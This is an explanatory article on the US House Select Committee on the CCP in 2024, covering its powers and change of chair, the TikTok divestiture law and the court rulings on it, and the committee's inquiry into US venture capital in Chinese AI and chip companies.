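# The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in 2024: TikTok, venture capital, chip tools and G42

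## The committee, its powers and the change of chair in April 2024

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is a US House of Representatives panel that investigates China's ruling party and recommends policy toward it. Its full title gives its subject as the "strategic competition" between the United States and the CCP. The House created the committee in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, The Wire China reported, and soon enlarged it from 16 members to 24, with 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired it until April 2024, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has chaired it since. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, was its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) in 2024.

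The committee matters to the history of AI policy because of four inquiries it pursued in 2024: TikTok's Chinese ownership, American venture capital in Chinese AI and chip companies, sales of chipmaking machines to China, and the Chinese ties of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. In all four it treated AI mainly as a contest with China over data, capital, chips and foreign partners. The inquiries did not cover how AI systems behave or how to make them safe.

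### What the House let the committee do

The committee's powers come from its founding resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023). The resolution gave the committee no legislative jurisdiction and no authority to act on any bill or resolution. Its "sole authority" was to investigate the CCP's economic, technological and security progress and its competition with the United States, and to submit policy recommendations.

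The committee could not handle bills, but the House otherwise gave it the authorities of a standing committee, a permanent panel such as Armed Services or Foreign Affairs. These include holding hearings and issuing subpoenas for testimony and documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). A company that received a letter from the committee therefore had to consider that a subpoena could follow. The resolution also let the committee study the sources and methods of US intelligence agencies where they were relevant to its subject. Its reports had to be unclassified and public, but they could include classified annexes.

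The House required the committee to submit its policy recommendations to the standing committees by 31 December 2023 and all its reports to the House by 31 December 2024. That left 2024 for getting others to act on recommendations the committee had already written.

In practice the committee held hearings, sent letters and published reports, while its members introduced bills in their own names and other committees dealt with them. The TikTok divestiture law of April 2024 began this way. In Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm*, Krishnamoorthi said the committee could draw attention to an issue, but somebody still had to get the bills through the committees with jurisdiction. The division of labour was the same in April 2026, when the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) announced on its press page that the Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced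 export-control bills.

The committee's work on Taiwan is the clearest case of its recommendations becoming law. Defense News reported that in 2023 the committee hosted war games in which the United States quickly ran out of munitions, and then made ten proposals for deterring an attack on the island. They included a war reserve stockpile in Taiwan and faster delivery of about $19 billion in delayed arms sales. Rob Wittman, a Republican who sat on both the China committee and Armed Services, told Roll Call that the proposals had informed the work of Armed Services, and much of the list went into the annual defence policy act for fiscal 2024.

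The committee's influence on the executive branch is harder to measure. In September 2023 it urged the Biden administration to sanction more Chinese officials over abuses against Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people of the Xinjiang region, and within two months the administration did so. Axios' *One year on, the House China committee is leading the debate* quoted the Uyghur activist Nury Turkel, who doubted that the pressure would have existed without the committee. He may be right, but the administration may already have been planning the sanctions when the committee asked for them, and the order of events doesn't show whether the request made a difference.

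### Export controls and investment rules

Much of what the committee wanted in technology lay with executive agencies, and a few terms recur.

*Export controls* are rules that forbid companies to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require them to get a licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces those on advanced chips and the machines for making them. BIS also keeps the *Entity List*, a list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence. A chip factory on the list can still sell its products, but its American suppliers need a licence, which BIS can refuse.

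*Outbound investment* is money that US persons put into foreign companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investment in US companies for risks to national security.

The select committee could urge BIS to add a company to the Entity List and could make an investor hand over the records of a deal, but it had no power to list the company or undo the deal.

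### The agenda for 2024

In December 2023, just before its deadline, the committee published a report with about 150 policy recommendations. Gallagher told Axios in February 2024 that the committee would spend the year turning the most important of them "into reality". Axios listed its priorities as banning TikTok or forcing its sale, passing a law on outbound investment, and reforming CFIUS to stop China-backed purchases of land near US military sites.

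All three needed either a new law or a change in how agencies applied an existing one, so the committee could not finish any of them alone. It could also act without a bill. That same month it published its report on venture capital, and it raised chip tools and G42 largely through letters to companies and officials.

By June 2024 the journalist Charles Hutzler thought the committee might already have had its largest effect. In ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024), he credited it with a more confrontational US policy toward China and with warning Wall Street and Silicon Valley to police their own Chinese investments. His claim is about attitudes as much as rules. It is plausible, since investors can drop a deal because they fear a hearing, but it is hard to check because Washington had been growing more hostile to Beijing before the committee existed, and the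 committee was partly a product of that hostility.

### Gallagher leaves and Moolenaar takes over

Gallagher had already said he would not run again in 2024. On 22 March he surprised colleagues by announcing he would leave in April, months before his term ended. His exit would leave the Republicans with only 217 members in the 435-seat House, according to Roll Call's *Rep. Mike Gallagher announces plans to leave Congress in April* (2024). Under Wisconsin law, the date also meant his seat would stay empty until after the November election. Defense News noted that a departure before 9 April would have brought an earlier special election.

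The founding resolution lets the Speaker of the House choose the chair. Moolenaar announced on 25 March that Speaker Mike Johnson had picked him. He was already a member of the committee but sat on no other national security committee. He also served on Appropriations, the House's spending committee, where he dealt with agriculture and labour. Gallagher, by contrast, sat on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees and led the Armed Services panel on cyber and information technology.

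Gallagher's resignation took effect at 5 pm on Wednesday, 24 April, according to his resignation letter, printed in the Congressional Record (2024). Other sources give different dates. Defense News gave his planned date as 19 April, The Diplomat's *Leadership Shift in the House China Select Committee* has 20 April, and a notice by the Clerk of the House of Representatives, *Offices of the Eighth Congressional District of Wisconsin to Remain Open*, has 25 April. He probably delayed leaving on purpose, since The Diplomat reported that he had stayed to help protect the package of security aid to which House leaders had attached the TikTok bill. According to the Record, that package also went to the president on 24 April. The House heard the formal announcement of Moolenaar as chair two days later.

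Moolenaar said he would focus on stopping the CCP from stealing American technology, co-opting businesses and harassing people in the United States, and on reducing dependence on China in critical supply chains. The last aim was close to his earlier work, which included a bill he introduced in the autumn of 2023 to deny green-energy tax benefits to companies with CCP ties. Krishnamoorthi told Roll Call that the committee was also still pushing, as it had under Gallagher, for a law against US investment in Chinese technology and defence companies.

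In August 2024 Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the US military and intelligence agencies, announced that Gallagher would head its defence work.

### Did the committee lose momentum?

The Diplomat predicted in April 2024 that the change of chair would slow the committee down, partly because Gallagher had used his seat on Armed Services to move the committee's Taiwan proposals into the defence bill, and Moolenaar had no such seat. It also pointed to disagreements among Republicans over how to confront Beijing and whether to renew the committee when its mandate ran out at the end of the year, and to other committees' worries about their own jurisdiction. Donald Trump had reversed himself and come out against the TikTok ban, and The Diplomat thought Moolenaar much less likely than Gallagher to contradict him in public.

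Despite the worry about renewal, the House re-established the committee on 3 January 2025 for two more years. It kept its size, still had no legislative power, and had to report by 31 December 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House also changed the committee's mandate from investigating the CCP's progress and its competition with the United States, the task set in 2023, to recommending ways of "countering" the party's threats to the United States and its allies and partners. The new mandate added ideological threats.

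The prediction about Trump proved more accurate. Early in 2025 NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that Republicans had released a 19-minute video about the committee's work that did not mention the TikTok law, the committee's best-known achievement. By then Trump did not want the law enforced as a ban. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee, called Moolenaar "strongly bipartisan" but complained of "a lack of energy and momentum". A staff member had told Politico in December 2024 that "the sheen is gone and the work is slowing down."

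Moolenaar replied that countering the CCP remained his first priority and that his commitment to the bipartisan agenda was "unwavering". He pointed out that Trump's first orders on trade and investment backed measures the committee had long sought, including wider limits on outbound investment and a stronger CFIUS.

The evidence of how much the committee slowed down is thin. It consists of remarks by an anonymous staff member and by a Democrat with reasons to criticise a Republican majority, plus a count of one hearing when the new Congress was only weeks old. Moolenaar's answer is incomplete too, because a president's orders are little evidence of the committee's own work. The most useful remark in the NOTUS article may be from an unnamed Republican China specialist, who said that committee Republicans had used their platform to push the Biden administration into a harder line, and wondered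 whether they would treat Trump's the same way. The committee can't pass bills and relies mostly on publicity, so under any chair it loses much of its influence if its majority is reluctant to embarrass the president.

### The charge of alarmism

About a third of House Democrats voted against creating the committee, The Diplomat noted, and some who voted for it feared that it would become partisan. A year later, Axios reported complaints that the committee was "one-sided" and spread alarm about China. It also reported that analysts warned that shutting out Chinese drug and biotech companies could weaken America's own advantage.

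In the same joint interview, the committee's leaders stressed how well the two parties worked together. Gallagher said he did not want the committee to sink into "partisan chaos", and Krishnamoorthi said its members preferred to focus on problems rather than personalities. That is a good answer to the fear of partisanship, and the committee's renewal in 2025 supports it, but it doesn't answer the charge of alarmism. Two parties can share an exaggerated view of a threat, and when they do, no one on the committee has much reason to challenge it.

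Criticism continued in March 2026, when The Nation (2026) ran an opinion article accusing the committee of overreach. The article argued that a panel with no power to make law or regulations was bullying universities and businesses, stifling academic freedom and shutting down exchange programmes. The committee can't close a programme itself, so a university that closes one after receiving a letter does so because it fears what may follow. Nobody has to prove anything in court before that happens, so the quality of the evidence in the letter matters a great deal.

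Even supporters of the committee concede some of this. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, and Michael Wessel, a public affairs consultant, wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* in November 2026. They argued for keeping the committee, but wrote that it had generally reflected the priorities of the majority that built it and had studied what China does far more closely than what America should do to strengthen itself. They also wanted Democrats to change its name and rhetoric to avoid demagoguery and anti-Asian racism.

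### The committee's uncertain future

In January 2026 Krishnamoorthi, who was running for the Senate, stepped down as ranking member, the committee's senior Democrat. In *Leader Jeffries Statement on the House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2026), Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, thanked him for three years of bipartisan work. The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with 'economic patriotism' agenda to lead Democrats* (2026) noted that his successor, Ro Khanna of California, had opposed the effort in Congress to force TikTok's sale. That effort had produced the committee's main legislative success.

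Democrats then won the House in November 2026. The committee's mandate ends with the current Congress, so the new majority will decide in January 2027 whether to continue it. Semafor reported on 11 November that Democrats on the Foreign Affairs Committee were lobbying their leaders to scrap it, arguing that other committees could do the job better. Jeffries said he would discuss the matter with the incoming committee leaders. Gregory Meeks, who is expected to chair Foreign Affairs, wants his panel to take over the work and says the panel is ready to oversee the administration's China policy, according to a report from Taiwan, Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026).

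Khanna and Moolenaar both want to keep the committee. Moolenaar cited the "high-stakes technology competition in AI" in a press statement of 9 November (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

Doshi and Wessel concede that the critics have a fair point about overlap, since the standing committees and two separate China commissions already do much of the same work. They reply that each standing committee deals only with its own part of China policy, and that no other China body in the legislative branch consists entirely of members of Congress. However, they would give the select committee a different job. One of the five aims they propose is finding a realistic way to cooperate with Beijing on problems they think nobody can solve without China, and their first example is AI.

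## The TikTok divestiture law: classified briefings and the court record

Judges examined the evidence in only one of the committee's four 2024 inquiries, the one into TikTok. The short-video app had about 170 million users in the United States. A California company ran it there, but the company's ultimate parent was ByteDance, a private firm that had operations in China and was partly owned by American funds. TikTok chooses most of what a user sees with a recommendation algorithm that learns from every video the user watches. ByteDance owned the algorithm and developed it in China.

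The U.S. government had tried to break that link before. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), Donald Trump issued two orders in August 2020, one restricting dealings with ByteDance and one requiring it to divest. Federal courts blocked the restrictions because they exceeded the president's emergency powers. The divestiture order went on hold in 2021 while the Biden administration negotiated a security agreement with ByteDance, but officials eventually decided that the company's proposal did not reduce the risks enough. A new law would give the government the authority that the courts had found the president lacked.

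### From bill to law in seven weeks

Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced the bill on 5 March 2024 and presented it to the press the next day. Krishnamoorthi called the bill "not a ban" but a choice, and implored ByteDance to sell so Americans could keep using the app (House Select Committee on the CCP, *'Divestment, Not Censorship'*, 2024).

The bill then went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had the power to act on it. Security officials briefed its members behind closed doors on 7 March, and the committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day.

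Also on 7 March, TikTok showed an unknown number of users a pop-up that described the bill as a "total ban" and urged them to phone their representatives. In *The Select* (2024), the House Select Committee on the CCP's weekly newsletter, the bill's sponsors called the message a lie and cited users who said they had to make the call before they could open the app. The sponsors also said TikTok seemed to be choosing users by location, and they presented the episode as proof that the CCP could use the app against Americans. The pop-up showed that TikTok could mobilise its users quickly, but it is weak evidence of covert manipulation because the company was openly campaigning against a bill aimed at it. The sponsors offered no evidence that Beijing had ordered it.

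The House passed the TikTok bill on 13 March by 352 votes to 65. House leaders then put a revised version into a larger national security bill, which the House passed on 20 April by 360 to 58. The Senate approved the combined foreign aid package on 23 April by 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it the next day. The March vote is the best measure of support for the TikTok bill because members voted on nothing else. In April, senators who wanted to send aid to Ukraine or Israel had to accept the TikTok provisions too.

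The main change between the two versions was the timetable. The *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* that the House passed in March gave ByteDance 180 days to divest TikTok, with no extension. That period would have ended on 21 October 2024 if counted from Biden's signature, two weeks before the presidential election. The final law allowed 270 days, which moved the deadline to 19 January 2025, the day before the next president took office.

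### What the law requires

The divestiture law is Division H of the US Congress' *Public Law 118-50* (2024). It restricts any "foreign adversary controlled application" and names ByteDance and TikTok. The president can add other apps if a foreign adversary controls the operator, users share content on the app, and it has more than a million monthly users. The president must also find that the app is a significant threat to national security, after a public notice and a report to Congress. The president cannot add apps used mainly for product, business or travel reviews.

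A company counts as controlled by a foreign adversary if any one of these is true:

- It is a foreign person with its home, headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in an adversary country. China is one of those countries.
- Such persons together own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly.
- It is subject to the direction or control of such a person, or of a company in which such persons own at least 20%.

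The law applies to the companies that distribute and host TikTok, not to individual users. After the deadline, app stores may not offer the app or its updates in the United States, and hosting companies may not provide the computing services that keep it running there. A company that violates the law faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accesses or updates the app as a result. For 170 million users, the maximum penalty is $850 billion. The Department of Justice's National Security Division handles enforcement, according to the department's *Foreign Adversary Apps*.

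The president may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if he certifies to Congress that ByteDance has a route to a sale, that there is evidence of significant progress, and that binding agreements are in place.

ByteDance can avoid the ban, or end it later, through a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine, after consulting the relevant agencies, that the deal ends the foreign adversary's control of the app and rules out any operational relationship between the app's US business and former affiliates that a foreign adversary still controls. Under the statute, these relationships include cooperation on operating a recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data.

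### Does the joint venture pass?

The arrangement under which TikTok has operated in the United States since January 2026 is a good test of those conditions. ByteDance transferred control of the US operations to TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, whose managing investors are Oracle, private-equity group Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm with ties to G42, Rozen reported for Reuters. ByteDance keeps 19.9% and licenses its algorithm to the venture.

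ByteDance's stake is a tenth of a percentage point below the ownership threshold, so it does not by itself make the venture foreign-controlled. But the law adds up the holdings of everyone based in an adversary country, including indirect ones, so another 0.1% held by anyone else based in China would be enough. The law's separate test of direction or control has no percentage threshold. A Bloomberg article excerpted in the House Select Committee on China's *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions* (2026) reported that ByteDance still controls the most valuable parts of the US business. The venture could still pass if ByteDance merely kept some businesses, such as advertising, separate from it, but it fails if ByteDance can tell it what to do, however small the stake.

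The algorithm is the harder problem, and the deal looks doubtful on the plain words of the statute. A licence usually leaves the owner with some rights over the software, and if ByteDance also supplies updates or engineering help, that very likely counts as cooperation over the algorithm's operation. The best argument for the deal is that a licence need not involve continuing cooperation, because ByteDance could hand over a copy and the venture could retrain it on American data and run it alone.

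The plan still counts as a qualified divestiture because the law leaves that decision to the president. Trump approved it in an executive order of 25 September 2025. Global Trade Alert, a database of government trade and investment measures, lists the order as in force from 23 January 2026. Anyone challenging a presidential determination under the law must file in the federal appeals court in Washington within 90 days. If that period began with the September order, it ended on 24 December 2025, before the venture had taken over.

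### Two fears, with different evidence

Supporters of the law feared that China would use TikTok to collect Americans' data and secretly change what they saw. The public evidence for the fear about data collection was much stronger.

The House report on the bill cited press accounts that TikTok collected users' precise locations, phone contacts and private messages. A draft of the security agreement also listed keystroke patterns. According to the FBI, if a user shared a contact list, TikTok could take any data stored in it, including names and photos of people who had never used the app. Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist the state's intelligence work and to give the state access to private data. The U.S. government told the courts that ByteDance had refused to stop sending American data to China to train the algorithm.

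All this established that China had the means and the legal power to obtain the data, but not that it had done so. At the sponsors' press conference, Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, said TikTok's chief executive had admitted that the CCP had access to user data. The Supreme Court did not base its decision on any such admission, and it allowed that China might not yet have used ByteDance to get the data.

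The public case on covert manipulation rested on ByteDance's control of the algorithm and on suspicion about particular results. Jamil Jaffer of George Mason University, a supporter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the algorithm had promoted videos about Osama bin Laden's manifesto while downgrading criticism of China's treatment of the Uyghurs. Such a pattern would be worrying, but it could also come from what users chose to watch or from commercial decisions about what to promote. In court, the government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States.

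Members of Congress received classified information about TikTok but disagreed about its significance. After a briefing in March 2024, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that nothing in it was unique to TikTok. The public can't tell whether she or the law's supporters judged the material better.

### The free-speech objection

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had access to a great deal of classified material and voted against the bill in March. He argued that shutting down newspapers, broadcasters and social media is what America's adversaries do, and that a democracy should trust its citizens to judge what they see. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the bill as a violation of the First Amendment and argued that it would silence millions of Americans.

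TikTok and a group of its users argued in court that no one could complete the sale within 270 days, so the law was in effect a ban. The government did not dispute the timing. The challengers said a ban would cut users off from their chosen publisher, their audience and other people's ideas. They also argued that Congress had singled out one speaker while leaving alone other apps that could collect just as much data, and that it had passed over milder remedies, such as disclosure rules, limits on data sharing or the security agreement ByteDance had already proposed.

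The sponsors replied that the bill regulated TikTok's ownership, not its content. Users could post the same videos under a new owner. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said at the press conference that the CCP had no more right to control TikTok than the Soviet Union had to control American television networks during the Cold War.

This is a strong answer to any claim ByteDance might make, since the First Amendment does not protect foreign organisations for what they do abroad. It works less well against American users, who would have no say in ByteDance's decision but would lose the app if it refused to sell. Some of the bill's supporters also stopped short of claiming that it was not a ban. *The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, a House Energy and Commerce Committee web page promoting the bill, said TikTok must divest or "face a ban".

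### What the courts decided

First Amendment cases depend heavily on how demanding a test the judges apply. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech for its content, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content. The government must then show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

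The appeals court in Washington upheld the law on 6 December 2024. The majority assumed strict scrutiny applied and held that the law survived it. It accepted both data collection and covert manipulation as compelling concerns. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have used intermediate scrutiny.

The Supreme Court took the case on 18 December, heard argument on 10 January 2025 and ruled on 17 January, two days before the deadline. No justice dissented. The unsigned opinion rested on narrower grounds than the appeals court's. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and held that the law faced at most intermediate scrutiny because keeping data from China is unrelated to what people say on TikTok.

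The justices relied only on the government's interest in data security. TikTok argued that the government's worry about manipulation was really a worry about content and tainted the whole law. The Court answered that Congress would have passed the same provisions for data security alone, on which the House report had concentrated. That answer is plausible for the sale requirement but less obviously right for the ban on cooperating over the algorithm, which looks at first like a rule about what people see. The Court accepted the government's explanation that ByteDance needs American data to train the algorithm, so cooperating over the algorithm tends to mean sharing the data.

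TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of spying. The justices deferred to Congress's prediction, which needed only to be a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. Their ruling therefore supports the view that Congress had good grounds to worry, but does not settle how likely the harm was. They also stressed that the holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other company would need its own analysis.

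The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the Court said it had decided the case on the public record alone. The public evidence was therefore more important than the classified briefings to members had suggested, because it was enough for the Court to uphold the law.

Two justices wrote separately. Sonia Sotomayor agreed that the law survived, but saw no need for the Court merely to assume that the First Amendment applied, because its precedents left no doubt that it did. Neil Gorsuch had serious reservations about treating the law as neutral towards content. He was glad that the Court had not considered the secret evidence or endorsed the manipulation argument, since what one person calls covert manipulation another may call "editorial discretion". He still voted to uphold the law, because he found the interest in protecting data compelling and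 thought the government had tried the alternatives. He did not know whether the law would work, and noted that a determined adversary might replace one surveillance app with another.

### A year of non-enforcement

TikTok went dark for American users on the evening of 18 January 2025 and began restoring service the next day. Trump took office on 20 January and told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) pointed out that Trump's order did not use the extension in the statute or claim any progress towards a sale. Presidents have wide discretion over whom to prosecute, but courts have sometimes struck down blanket policies of non-enforcement. A court could consider this policy only if someone harmed by the order sued.

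Trump issued further orders through 2025. Even with its one extension, the law would have given ByteDance only until 19 April 2025, so the joint venture came nine months after the latest date the law allowed. App stores that carried TikTok in the meantime relied on the administration's assurance that they had broken no law. The government told the Supreme Court that it has five years to bring such cases, so a later attorney general could in principle still bring them.

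Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the ban, complained in January 2026 that the White House had released almost no details of the deal and had not said whether the algorithm was free of Chinese influence. He wanted Congress to investigate. Other critics of the law, Masnick, Bode and colleagues, noted in July 2026 in *tiktok ban*, a series of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, that ByteDance still had its 19.9% stake and that Americans were using the same app as before. To them, this suggested that the alarm had always been baseless. The facts are equally consistent with a real danger and an administration that accepted a weak remedy.

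### The committee and the new owners

Moolenaar said in 2025 that he would bring the venture's leaders to a public hearing in 2026. By that summer the plan had become a roundtable on 15 September with Will Farrell, the venture's chief security officer. Adam Presser, its chief executive, was not expected to attend.

TikTok withdrew on 27 August. According to Moolenaar, the company said that a settlement between Meta and state attorneys general prevented it from answering questions about child safety. He told Bloomberg that the committee had not planned to ask any. He did not know whether the venture or ByteDance had decided to withdraw, and said this went "to the heart of the concerns" about TikTok's ownership and loyalties. His doubt is reasonable, but the withdrawal is weak evidence of who controls TikTok, because a company facing lawsuits over child safety has its own reasons to avoid public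 questioning.

In the House Select Committee on China's *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions* (2026), Moolenaar described five months of negotiation and said he still wanted TikTok's executives to answer questions in public before the end of the year. He did not mention a subpoena, though the committee can issue one.

By 5 December 2026, TikTok had agreed to take part in a public roundtable scheduled for 15 December, according to *The Information* (2026), a summary by the Russian newspaper Kommersant of a report from the American technology site of that name. The committee plans to ask about China's possible influence over the algorithm and the protection of Americans' data.

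## US venture capital in Chinese AI and chips: investment records

Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi published the results of the committee's inquiry into US venture capital on 8 February 2024, a month before they introduced the TikTok bill. Venture capital firms raise money from pension funds, university endowments, wealthy families and others to buy stakes in young companies. In *The CCP's Investors* (2024), the House Select Committee concluded that five US firms had put at least $3 billion into Chinese AI and chip companies that it considered harmful to the United States or complicit in repression. The largest sum in the inquiry was one Californian firm's investment in ByteDance. Much of the evidence came from the firms' own files.

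### How the committee gathered and sorted the records

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) said in its press release that it chose firms that were, according to public data, among the leading US venture investors in Chinese AI. In July 2023 it wrote to GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Walden International and Qualcomm Ventures, the investment arm of the chip designer Qualcomm. In October it added Sequoia Capital, whose Chinese arm was called Sequoia Capital China.

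Each firm identified its investments in the two sectors and gave details of some of them. The committee also read internal investment memos and interviewed senior executives at several firms. The investments it described date from 2001 to 2023, before Sequoia and GGV separated their Chinese businesses. Both firms announced those separations in 2023.

The records are incomplete. GSR cited Chinese data rules and gave only a combined figure of $15 million for five companies. Another firm told the committee that its staff in China were "scared to death" of handing over even basic information. The committee was therefore probably right that its totals understate what the five venture capital firms invested.

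To decide which companies aided the military, surveillance or repression in Xinjiang, the committee started with US government blacklists. It then added unlisted companies based on Chinese press reports, company websites and procurement records. IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, counted six citations of its research.

The companies' links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, range from direct to remote. EverSec, a cybersecurity company, won a contract from a branch of the PLA. SinoITS, which makes software for recognising vehicles and pedestrians, is on the list because it shares a laboratory with a university that does research for the PLA. The committee also counted GGV's investment in Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, although GGV sold its stake in 2012 and the military ties the committee described date from 2017.

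### Taking the $3 billion apart

The headline figure covers companies that facilitate human rights abuses, contract with the Chinese military *or* strengthen China's chip supply chain. That "or" was easily lost. Reuters' *US lawmakers accuse VC firms of funding Chinese military-linked firms* (2024) described the whole $3 billion as money for companies that support the military and repression in Xinjiang. The committee's own tables show something more mixed:

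| Group of companies | Amount invested |
|---|---|
| AI: blacklisted over human rights abuses | about $138 million |
| AI: other links to surveillance or forced labour | about $24 million |
| AI: ByteDance | about $1,412 million |
| AI: blacklisted for supporting the PLA | about $197 million |
| AI: other links to the PLA or its contractors | about $154 million |
| Chips: links to the PLA or other specific security concerns | about $189 million |
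| Chips: all companies, including those in the row above | more than $1 billion |

ByteDance accounts for nearly three-quarters of the $1.9 billion in AI and almost half of the $3 billion. Without it, the AI total falls to about $513 million. The committee included ByteDance partly because of TikTok and partly for its conduct in China, such as an agreement to help the police ministry's publicity bureau improve the image of police departments. Supporters of the divestiture law may find that reasonable, but it is a different accusation from building face recognition for the police in Xinjiang.

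Even that sum is based on a broad definition of AI. It includes investments in two space companies, a genomics company and a maker of smart farm equipment used by cotton growers in Xinjiang. The committee listed generative AI separately and found only two investments, worth a combined $32 million. Nearly all of that went to Moonshot AI, a developer of large AI models that Sequoia Capital China began funding in March 2023.

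The chip total is less precise. The report puts it at more than $1 billion and the press release at $1.2 billion, spread over more than 150 companies. Walden made about 140 of the investments and disclosed most of them as ranges, so its share alone could be between $833 million and $2.2 billion. The committee counted every chip company because it believed any investment in the sector helps China against the United States. For most of these companies, the records show only that they were Chinese and worked in chips.

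That leaves roughly $700 million for companies other than ByteDance that the committee tied to the military, surveillance, forced labour or another specific security concern. The true figure is higher, because the firms left some amounts out.

The committee also counted investments from the firms' Chinese-currency funds, so not all of the money was American. It argued that these funds shared managers, contacts and a name with the dollar funds, and that some had US investors. Sequoia told the committee that its own Chinese-currency funds had no US investors. Counting these funds makes a large difference for a company such as 4Paradigm, an AI developer that received about $81 million from Sequoia Capital China, about $76 million of it in Chinese currency.

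### What the files say about particular companies

Between 2018 and February 2020, Walden invested Chinese currency worth more than $65 million in Intellifusion, which makes face-recognition systems. Intellifusion had won an award for security businesses in Xinjiang in 2017. Walden's internal memo praised the company's work with Chinese police forces and listed its expansion into Xinjiang as a "pro" of the deal. BIS put Intellifusion on the Entity List in June 2020. The memo is some of the best evidence in the report because it shows that Walden knew about the Xinjiang business before the US government acted.

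GGV began investing in Megvii, another face-recognition company, in February 2019 and put in between $15 million and $20 million. A memo written three months earlier noted with approval that government bodies, including the police ministry, used Megvii's technology, but it did not mention possible abuse as a risk. GGV replied that it had known of no abuse at the time, that US banks were then working on Megvii's stock-market listing, and that the prospectus described the technology as meant for civil purposes. It later tried to sell its shares but struggled to find buyers. GGV may not have known how the police used the software, but it had an obvious reason to ask, because about two-thirds of Megvii's revenue that year came from Chinese surveillance projects.

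The committee described the evidence on 4Paradigm in two ways. According to the full report, the company contracted to supply a PLA academy with software for command decisions. The committee's *Summary of Select Committee Investigation Findings on American Venture Capital* (2024) described this as AI for the military's "autonomous weapons systems". A week earlier, Ngor Luong, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) that the contract was for decision-making software and software that helps people and machines work together. Luong's account supports the full report's version, and the summary's claim goes further than either.

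The most important chip company in the report is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. Walden first invested in 2001, about a year after SMIC's founding, and put in about $52 million in total. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on SMIC's board until 2018. For much of that time, the US government did not object. It called SMIC a "trusted customer" in 2007, according to ABS News Service's *American Firms Invested $1 Billion in Chinese Chips, Lawmakers Find* (2024).

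In October 2021, Walden invested $35 million in SJSemi, a company that SMIC had helped to found. BIS had already put both SMIC and SJSemi on the Entity List over their military ties. The deal was legal because the list restricts exports, not investment, and it is the clearest example of the gap that the committee wanted Congress to close.

### Expertise, contacts and credibility

The committee argued that the investors' help was as valuable as their money. Venture capitalists often sit on company boards, recruit managers, find customers and introduce other investors. A well-known backer can also persuade others that a company is worth funding.

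Tan said he had advised AMEC, a Chinese maker of chip tools, on strategy and team building, and had brought it shareholders, partners and customers. Walden told the committee it often helped companies find talent and investors. GGV ran a financial training programme with Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2020, when the US government was investigating TikTok, a Sequoia partner reportedly pressed officials for a solution that would keep the app running in the United States.

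These examples show that the firms offered help, but not how much difference it made. Many of the statements are also advertising, since investors competing for deals have a strong incentive to exaggerate their usefulness. The report cites research showing that Chinese companies with foreign venture backing were more likely to list their shares abroad, but foreign investors may have picked companies that were already likely to do so.

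Luong cited Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company, as an example of American investment lending credibility. Backing from Intel's investment arm raised the company's profile and led a state-backed Chinese fund to invest as well. This single case suggests that a small American investment could attract a larger Chinese one.

Tan became head of Intel in 2025 and faced a dispute over his Chinese ties that year. The committee had already published much of Walden's record, but the timing does not show that its findings prompted the dispute.

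### Would the companies have found the money anyway?

In its summary, the committee asked whether China could have built world-class AI and chip industries without these investments, but it did not try to answer. A case study of only companies that received American money can't settle the question, because it has nothing to compare them with.

The wider figures suggest that most of these companies had other sources of funding. CSET used the commercial database Crunchbase to examine deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. US investors took part in 401 of 2,299 deals, or 17 per cent. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, 37 per cent of all the money the companies raised, but CSET could not tell how much of the $40.2 billion came from Americans. It concluded that Chinese investors were dominant and that US investment appeared limited, though still worth tracking.

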